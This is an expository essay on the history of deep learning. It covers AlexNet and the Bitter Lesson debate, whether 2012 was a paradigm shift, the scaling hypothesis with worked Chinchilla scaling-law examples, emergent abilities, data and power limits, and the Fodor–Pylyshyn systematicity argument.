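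$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j \qquad\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well word $i$'s query matches word $j$'s key. The right-hand formula turns these matches into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the left-hand formula uses them to average the values. Backpropagation trains all the weights involved, as it trained AlexNet's filters. The training procedure carried over from images to language, but the architecture had to change.

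In the board game Go, the training examples changed as well. Sutton writes that early Go programmers worked enormously hard to use human knowledge so that their programs would need less search. Success came from combining large-scale search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate which positions lead to a win. AlphaZero used this approach for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and its successor MuZero added 57 Atari video games. This range is broad, but it includes only games with a clear score, and people wrote the search as a separate procedure. The phrase "one training procedure" is therefore fair for adjusting weights by backpropagation but too strong for whole systems.

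### How quickly researchers switched

Most contest entrants switched to deep networks before much of this evidence existed. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' account, reports that the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks in 2013, as did almost all teams in 2014, when the number of teams rose from 24 to 36. The winning top-5 error in 2014 was 6.7%. Older systems based on Fisher vectors continued to perform strongly through that year.

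Publications show a similar change. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) estimated how many AI papers used each method between 1993 and 2018. The number of deep learning papers began rising rapidly in 2013, while the numbers for other methods stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

Koch and Peterson attribute part of the speed of this switch to benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI researchers compare their systems. If a paper's importance depends on beating the best score, the safest career choice is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. The speed of the switch shows that the result was convincing, but these incentives probably made the result look more decisive than the evidence alone would have.

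### How much knowledge people still build in

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once led MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that convolution is itself human knowledge. People designed it because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the architecture and the training regime, and they collect and label the data. Brooks argues that deep learning still depends on human ingenuity, only in different places.

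He also thinks networks do badly where their designers have left knowledge out. His example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one network read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had already accepted that convolution builds in prior knowledge. They wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of object recognition, so a network needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have". Sutton also mentions that modern networks build in convolution. But convolution assumes only that nearby pixels are related and that the same patterns occur all over an image. These assumptions are much more general than those in SIFT, and the network still has to learn what the patterns are.

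If built-in knowledge makes up for missing data, it should become less necessary as datasets grow, and something like this happened. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. It has no built-in rule that neighbouring patches matter more than distant ones. Trained only on the contest's 1.2 million images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with hundreds of millions of images it did better. This result is a strong reply to Brooks but not a complete one, because people still designed the patches and attention layers and chose the training data.

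Brooks's objections about cost have proved partly right. He expected the slowdown of Moore's law to make Sutton's advice impractical, but AI chips have continued to deliver more performance per dollar. His warning that the computing would become too expensive for universities has held up better. Koch and Peterson describe how control of the research agenda passed to large technology companies, which had the data and the computers.

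The value of built-in knowledge also depends on the problem. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how subatomic particles behave, are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that Sutton's lesson applies mostly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Image recognition fits that description because nobody has a formula for what a dog looks like, whereas physicists can write down their symmetries exactly.

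Vision researchers are still having this argument. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a post from a Brown University laboratory, responds to Vincent Sitzmann's claim that three-dimensional models of a scene are a hand-crafted representation of the kind Sutton warned against. It argues that three-dimensional shape is a measurable property of the world, so data about it is as raw as a photograph. Learning from this data may also be more efficient, since some systems that generate 3D objects learn from fewer than a million examples, while image generators use billions of pictures. The post says this comparison needs more careful measurement.

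### Whether the hardware chose the method

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is an obvious candidate, since it took off on GPUs, chips that Nvidia had built for video games. Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over because it could exploit GPUs and large datasets more fully than other families of methods could, and not because of any major intellectual advance.

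After 2012, luck became less important because chipmakers began designing processors for deep learning. Dotan and Milli describe this change, along with the free deep learning software that Facebook and Google developed. Each investment made deep learning easier to use and other methods less attractive by comparison.

Sutton's essay suggests in reply that a method's ability to use cheap computation is a real advantage, not an accident. There is also some evidence that neural networks did not depend on GPUs in particular. Bengio and colleagues mention earlier speech researchers who used two other kinds of chip and found that, with enough processing power, neural networks could compete with the best systems. But nobody knows how well other methods would have done with decades of similar investment, so the hardware explanation is hard to rule out.

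### Learning from data before 2012

The move from rules to learning began before AlexNet. Haigh, in *Between the Booms*, a history of AI in the decades before deep learning, traces it to IBM's work on speech in the 1970s. Fred Jelinek's group estimated from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, instead of writing down the rules of English. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process a sentence. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing by about 1992.

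What set AlexNet apart from most of these systems was how much it left to training:

| System | What people specify | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system of the 1980s | Rules, and the symbols they use | Nothing |
| IBM's speech recogniser | The form of the statistical model | Its probabilities |
| Typical ImageNet entry of 2011 | Features such as SIFT | The statistical model of patches and the final classifier |
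| AlexNet | Layers, including convolution | Features and classifier |
| Vision transformer | Patches and attention layers | Features, classifier, and which patches to relate |

LeNet-5 would go in the same row as AlexNet, and Bengio and colleagues describe AlexNet as basically LeCun's kind of network with "a few novelties". Still, known parts can achieve something together that they could not achieve separately. AlexNet made a known but neglected approach the best available for a problem that most vision researchers cared about.

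### Was it a paradigm shift?

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions called exemplars. When a paradigm fails to solve a growing number of problems, the field may enter a crisis and move to a new paradigm.

Parts of this fit 2012 well. AlexNet served as an exemplar, since researchers took its success on one contest as a sign that similar networks would solve many other problems. There was even a mild crisis, as progress on object detection slowed between 2010 and 2012. Dotan and Milli add that researchers committed to deep learning can respond to failure by adjusting the architecture, or by blaming a shortage of data or compute, without giving up the basic approach. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientists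 protecting their core hypotheses in a similar way.

Kuhn also argued that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that no neutral standard exists for comparing them. That seems a poor fit for the ImageNet contest, where every team labelled the same images and was scored on the same scale. Dotan and Milli reply that the choice of test was not neutral, because a contest with more than a million training images and no penalty for using more compute favours deep learning. Other methods were often better with small datasets and at causal and logical reasoning. This is a fair criticism of treating ImageNet as a test of every method's worth, but it is a less persuasive objection to AlexNet's result, since vision researchers did want to recognise objects in photographs.

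The biggest difference from Kuhn's examples is that AlexNet brought no new theory. Mass is defined differently in Newton's and Einstein's physics, but support vector machines and neural networks are not rival theories about the world. Dotan and Milli therefore prefer to call deep learning a "model-type".

The answer also depends on how broadly "paradigm" is defined. Bengio and colleagues count only two in AI, one based on logic and symbols and the other on learning in brain-inspired networks. By that count, AlexNet belongs to a tradition that goes back to the 1950s. Dhar (2024), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, counts four: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning, and the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. He separates deep learning from earlier machine learning because it removed the need to design features by hand. But he says the move from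 specialised applications to general-purpose systems came with a later paradigm, so on his account AlexNet was only one step towards it.

Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, find a different kind of break, in how researchers use connectionism to explain the brain and mind. Connectionism is the idea that intelligence emerges from many simple units working together. They divide it into a classical form before about 2010 and a modern form after. Classical connectionists built networks to explore what their theories implied, and did not think that a good fit to the data proved a model correct. Modern connectionists tend to treat accurate prediction as the goal, and some equate it with understanding. This is a substantial change in what cognitive scientists count as success. Koch and Peterson date a similar change among engineers to the 1980s, when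 the US defence research agency DARPA began judging speech recognisers by their accuracy on recordings they had not been given before.

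## Why would larger networks lead to general intelligence?

In 2012 Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve image recognition. The scaling hypothesis is the similar but broader prediction that neural networks will become generally intelligent, without another fundamental invention, if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. Its supporters base their argument on the human brain, on what a system has to learn to predict text well, and on how regularly a network's errors fall as it grows.

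### The strong and weak versions

The best-known argument that larger networks would lead to general intelligence is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern was responding to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Both models had learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of Internet writing. Although nobody had designed it to, GPT-3 could also pick up a new task, such as unscrambling a word, from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

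In the strong version of the hypothesis, researchers need only find an architecture that scales, such as convolution or attention, and then train ever larger networks. Sophisticated behaviour would then emerge "naturally as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". Gwern illustrates this with arithmetic. A network can reduce its errors on a few thousand sums by memorising them, which is easier than learning to add. But it can't memorise every sum on the Internet, so with enough data and training, learning to add becomes the simplest way to predict the text.

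Gwern attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It holds that researchers still have to invent the right algorithms, roughly one for each module of a mammal's brain, and that scale makes each of them powerful. Unlike the strong version, it allows that several more breakthroughs may be needed.

OpenAI bet on the strong version. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet, and Gwern quotes him as saying that once the data and computing power existed, the missing ingredient was "conviction" that known methods would work. OpenAI's technical writing was more restrained. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) predicted that larger language models would perform better and learn from fewer examples, a forecast about language modelling, not general intelligence. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern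 recalls that many researchers were unimpressed even by GPT-3 and scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger for moderate gains in test scores.

### The argument from the brain

The human brain is an intelligent network of fairly simple units. Gwern writes that it looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, with language and logic as relatively minor additions. If evolution got from apes to people mostly by enlarging an existing brain design, engineers might get from weak networks to strong ones in the same way.

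The brain proves only that biological networks can be generally intelligent. In a draft reposted as *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gwern concedes that most artificial networks are a caricature of real neurobiology, but repeats the old reply that planes fly without flapping their wings. The analogy implies that an artificial network need not copy the brain to be intelligent, but also that the brain's success is weak evidence about a system that works so differently. A child also learns to speak from far less language than GPT-3 needed.

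The same draft explains why the hypothesis looked hopeless for so long. As in Sutton's account, methods with built-in knowledge do better while computing power is scarce, so the method that scales best tends to look worst in early experiments. This plausibly describes neural networks before AlexNet. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failure on insufficient scale. The hypothesis is testable only if it predicts what a given increase in scale will achieve.

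### The argument from predicting text

Internet text is a product of human thought. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that this text records political argument, mathematical reasoning and the recall of historical facts, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modelling what those kinds of thinking produce.

Gwern describes how this might happen, measuring a model's errors in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. An untrained model has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3. At around 2, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

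After that, large gains in understanding produce tiny gains in the score. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" needs one extra bit. The sentence has more than 70 characters, so this adds less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors such as having a dead character speak ten sentences later affect the score even less. People score about 0.7 bits by Gwern's estimate, and the gap between the best models of 2020 and people would contain most of what we call reasoning. Gwern asks how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it could predict every text as well as a person.

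Results published two years later show a weakness in using the average as a measure. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla model on several collections of text. On web pages it averaged 0.667 bits per byte (roughly one character of English), slightly better than Gwern's figure for people. Yet Chinchilla answered only 31.9% of high-school mathematics questions correctly on a four-option test, where guessing would get 25%.

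The comparison is rough, since the human estimates come from other texts and vary widely (Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments gave 0.6 to 1.3 bits). But it suggests how a model can match people on average while reasoning worse than they do, by knowing far more names, dates and stock phrases than any person. Gwern set a much harder condition, that the model do as well as a person on every string of text. Later models became far better at mathematics, though with new training methods as well as greater scale.

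Gwern also had doubts about the argument before GPT-3. Text might contain so little evidence of reasoning that a model would need more text than exists to learn to reason, or a larger model might keep learning facts without learning anything deeper. The argument shows that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but not that training will produce one.

### Kaplan's scaling laws

Scaling laws supply the predictions that the argument from the brain lacks. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. For language models, the error is the loss on the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, the loss over $n$ tokens is

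$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed three power laws:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

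Here $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode tokens and their positions), $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the training compute. The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ depend on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. Each law holds when the other quantities do not limit performance, and the third assumes that developers divide their compute optimally between model size and data.

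The exponents are small, so progress is steady but requires large increases in scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$, a fall of 5%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much compute. The regularity impressed supporters, since some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The details of the design mattered little compared with scale. Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. GPT-3 then continued the trend at more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the study.

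Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, says the formulas are this precise only within one model family, one data distribution and one training procedure. Even under those conditions, researchers can fail to find the formulas. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the usual law extends down to networks of 4 million parameters, but only if researchers choose settings such as the learning rate very carefully. Trying 16 combinations of settings at each size was not enough to estimate the law reliably, but trying 256 was.

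### Hoffmann's law and a worked example

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary and led the team to undervalue data. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters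 (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. The result supported the use of scaling laws, but it also showed that a scaling law can fit its data well and still lead developers to choose a poor balance of size and data.

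Their formula combines size and data:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E = 1.69$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the real unpredictability of text.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$, with $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$, is the extra loss from having a finite network.
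- $B/D^{\beta}$, with $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$, is the extra loss from training on finite data.

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to compute the gradients.

For Chinchilla, $N = 7 \times 10^{10}$ and $D = 1.4 \times 10^{12}$, which gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94$$

Only the last two terms, 0.247 in total, can shrink. This is the reducible loss. Now suppose a developer has ten times the compute and splits it equally, multiplying both $N$ and $D$ by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The model has 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and

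$$L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86$$

The reducible loss has fallen to 0.175, or by 29%, while the total loss has fallen by less than 4%.

The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their own values are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Repeating the example with both sets:

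| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that scaling cannot remove, $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible loss, Chinchilla | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss, ten times the compute | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| Fall in reducible loss | 29% | 34% |
| Fall in total loss | 3.7% | 2.7% |

The new fit supports the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because each answer costs less to produce.

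The most important constant for the scaling hypothesis is $E$, the loss that doesn't shrink with scale. If $E$ comes entirely from randomness in the text, unlimited scaling leads to a perfect predictor. But $E$ could also include patterns that no transformer would learn at any size, and the fit can't distinguish these from randomness because the curve could look exactly the same.

### Emergent abilities

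The hypothesis also needs a link between loss and ability, because a 4% fall in total loss doesn't sound like a step towards general intelligence. GPT-3 provided the main evidence for this link. Its loss seems to have been about a quarter lower than GPT-2's (about 1.7, compared with 2.3 in the same unit), and this improvement in prediction brought the new ability to learn from examples. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but the two figures in that comparison appear to be in different units.

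The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts that a good enough predictor would be intelligent in principle, but not that the next affordable increase in size must bring another noticeable gain. It objects that most enthusiasts are generalising from one step, since the only premise they offer for expecting another gain is that GPT-3 is better than GPT-2.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected more cases of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Scores on tests of these abilities stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

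| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Solving mathematics word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

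The last case suggests that critics should be wary of blaming a network's failures on its design. When GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, its developers suggested that its architecture or training task might be at fault, and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design as GPT-3, simply by being larger. But if emergent abilities can't be predicted from the behaviour of smaller models, supporters can't promise that larger ones will gain the abilities still missing.

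Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the sudden jumps come mostly from how researchers keep score. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer has $L$ digits (here $L$ is a length, not a loss). If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^L$. For a five-digit answer:

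| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 97% | 86% |

Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a late, steep rise when a test accepts only perfect answers. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. The researchers could also make abilities seem to emerge in image networks, where nobody had reported this, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

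Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already falling at model sizes where the scores were still at chance. But they thought the scoring method could explain only part of the jumps, since some appear on tasks where the model just picks a category.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer stronger evidence that some thresholds are real. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and plotted test scores against loss instead of size. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exams and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the threshold remained even when the team used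 a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the right option. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists other tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where performance jumps even on continuous measures.

Schaeffer's explanation probably covers most of the early cases, but not all. It also matters less for the hypothesis than it might seem, because a model's usefulness can still rise suddenly even if the underlying skill grows slowly. For example, a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model that gets most digits right may still be of little use for arithmetic. The explanation does offer some hope of predicting such a rise.

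### Predicting what a larger model can do

OpenAI had some early success predicting how well larger models would perform. Before finishing GPT-4 in 2023, it used models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. Performance on individual problems improved less steadily with scale, and on some it got worse before it got better.

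*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse. Small changes in method also affected the results. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one laboratory's experiments and a smooth one in another's.

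Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip the loss and predict accuracy $Q$ directly from training compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$A$ and $\alpha$ take different values for each test. After fitting the formula to smaller models, they predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute on twelve tests. The average error was 2 percentage points, but the error on grade-school mathematics was 5.6 points. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict when a model will first acquire an ability. The formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute, which is close to assuming the scaling hypothesis for each test.

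More flexible methods have improved the forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from the training records of other models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a standard formula. These forecasts are still for existing tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers hadn't tried the earlier scaling-law methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to what general intelligence would require.

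Loss is also a weaker guide to ability when models are trained differently. Du's models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, but they shared the same data and architecture. Other researchers have found models with almost identical loss and substantially different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that further training, such as training to follow instructions, can greatly change task performance without increasing the compute used for training on text prediction.

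Still, larger models tend to improve at many things at once. Kearns found that size predicts scores so strongly that statistical methods meant to separate a model's abilities mostly end up measuring its number of parameters. This supports the idea that scale produces broad competence and not just unrelated skills. It is weaker evidence for general intelligence, because models may have memorised some test questions, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can alter their scores.

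### Diminishing returns

Under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the worked example, the first lowers it by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. Whether the benefits also shrink depends on what a model must learn to reduce the remaining loss. If Gwern is right that removing the last bits of loss requires the hardest reasoning, the smaller reductions could be more valuable.

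*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) argues that the benefits of scaling are running out. Shukla fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and treats 90% as a stand-in for general intelligence. The curve reaches 90% at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but beyond 10<sup>27</sup> each tenfold increase adds less than one point. He concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to general intelligence.

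This is a weak argument. Scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, even if the models keep improving at harder tasks. Shukla also bases the curve on only two models and mistakenly uses Hoffmann's exponent for parameters, 0.34, as the exponent for compute. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, its exponent is $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about 0.15, so his curve flattens too early. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026 than in the four years before, according to the evaluation group METR's calculations from the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026).

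### The supply of text

Under Hoffmann's law, larger models need proportionally more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

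By Hoffmann's estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, almost the entire stock of text. Training it would take about 1.75 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, some 35 times the training compute of Grok 4. If the largest training runs continue to grow fivefold a year, and if developers use all that compute to train on new text, they will reach this scale in late 2027.

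Progress could continue for a time after the supply of new text ran out. If the data stopped at 300 trillion tokens and the network kept growing, the reducible loss could still fall to about 0.036 under Hoffmann's formula, about 85% below Chinchilla's. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies the formula to hundreds of times more data than the formula was based on. Developers have also found other training material, including model-written text and problems whose answers a program can check. As of December 2026, the shortage of human text limits the original training method in the near term, but not necessarily the growth of training.

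### Power and money

Electricity may become a limit soon afterwards. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, roughly 400 times as many as Grok 4's training used, would be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach that size in the first half of 2029, so developers would have to slow down before the end of the decade or find more power than Epoch AI expected. As of November 2026, power shortages had not slowed this growth.

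Companies have spent more on training than many researchers expected. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, which some already thought extravagant. Gwern replied that even a model 100 times larger would cost about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Companies have since paid for much larger increases. But if the cost of a training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will go from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years. Better algorithms and cheaper chips can make a given loss cheaper to reach, but investors would pay for runs on that scale only if they expected the models to earn the money back.

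## Do neural networks lack the rule-like structure of human thought?

Some of the loss that scaling can't remove may come from regularities that neural networks never learn. Critics have long argued that networks lack compositionality, the ability to understand and produce new combinations of known parts by rule. They say human thought follows rules that apply to anything of the right kind, so someone who learns a new verb can use it at once in any sentence, whereas a network only learns associations between the particular things in its training data. If they are right, a larger network would cover more cases without ever acquiring the rules.

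### The argument from systematicity

The classic version of this criticism dates from 1988, when backpropagation had just made neural networks popular among psychologists. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind can't be a neural network in any sense that matters to psychology. Jerry Fodor was a philosopher and Zenon Pylyshyn a cognitive scientist. Their argument has five steps:

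1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it. If the thought consists of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged by a rule, then a mind that can form one arrangement has everything it needs to form the other.
4. Networks don't explain it. A network could represent "John loves Mary" as a single pattern with no part that stands for John, so it could easily have one of these thoughts without the other.
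5. Engineers can wire a network to carry out the operations of a symbol system. But then the symbol system explains the systematicity, and the network is only the hardware.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the second step with a phrase book. A tourist might memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. The example also lets Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid the older, more contested premise that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences.

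The fifth step limits what the argument implies about AI. The brain is a network of neurons, and on this view it runs a symbol system. So even if all five steps are right, deep learning could still lead to general intelligence if training produces a network that handles symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the original debate was about how to explain systematic behavior, and that nobody denied a network could produce it. Their example is a language with only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A simple list would handle this language perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three.

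Anyone asking whether deep learning can reach general intelligence will care more about what a system does than about how it does it. How it works still matters, because a system that looks up its answers in a list will fail on any sentence that isn't on the list.

### The replies of Smolensky and Chalmers

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who worked on neural networks, accepted that systematicity comes almost automatically in symbol systems but takes some ingenuity to achieve in networks. His solution starts from a weakness of the simplest networks, which have one unit for each concept. Such a network represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" in exactly the same way, by switching on the units for John, Mary and loving.

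Smolensky's networks also represent the role that each person plays. John and Mary are lists of numbers, $\mathbf{j}$ and $\mathbf{m}$, and so are the roles of lover, $\mathbf{r}_1$, and loved one, $\mathbf{r}_2$. The network combines them as

$$\mathbf{j}\otimes\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{m}\otimes\mathbf{r}_2$$

where the tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other to make a grid. Suppose $\mathbf{j}=(1,2)$, $\mathbf{m}=(3,1)$, $\mathbf{r}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{r}_2=(0,1)$. Then the two thoughts become different grids:

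$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Mary loves John} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either grid by $\mathbf{r}_1$ recovers the lover. The method works with any role vectors at right angles to each other. Each person has a separate column in this example, but with other role vectors every number in the grid can carry information about both people.

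Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when they wanted to know why minds must be. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their complaint that the basic theory of networks is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic wiring. The same work describes a later argument by the philosopher Ken Aizawa that having thoughts made of parts doesn't guarantee systematicity either, which is a problem for both sides. One could write a symbol system whose rules allow John only as the lover. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but say that such a system would need an extra rule with no obvious purpose, so symbol systems are still systematic by default. That seems fair, though it turns the third step from a guarantee into a claim about which design is simpler.

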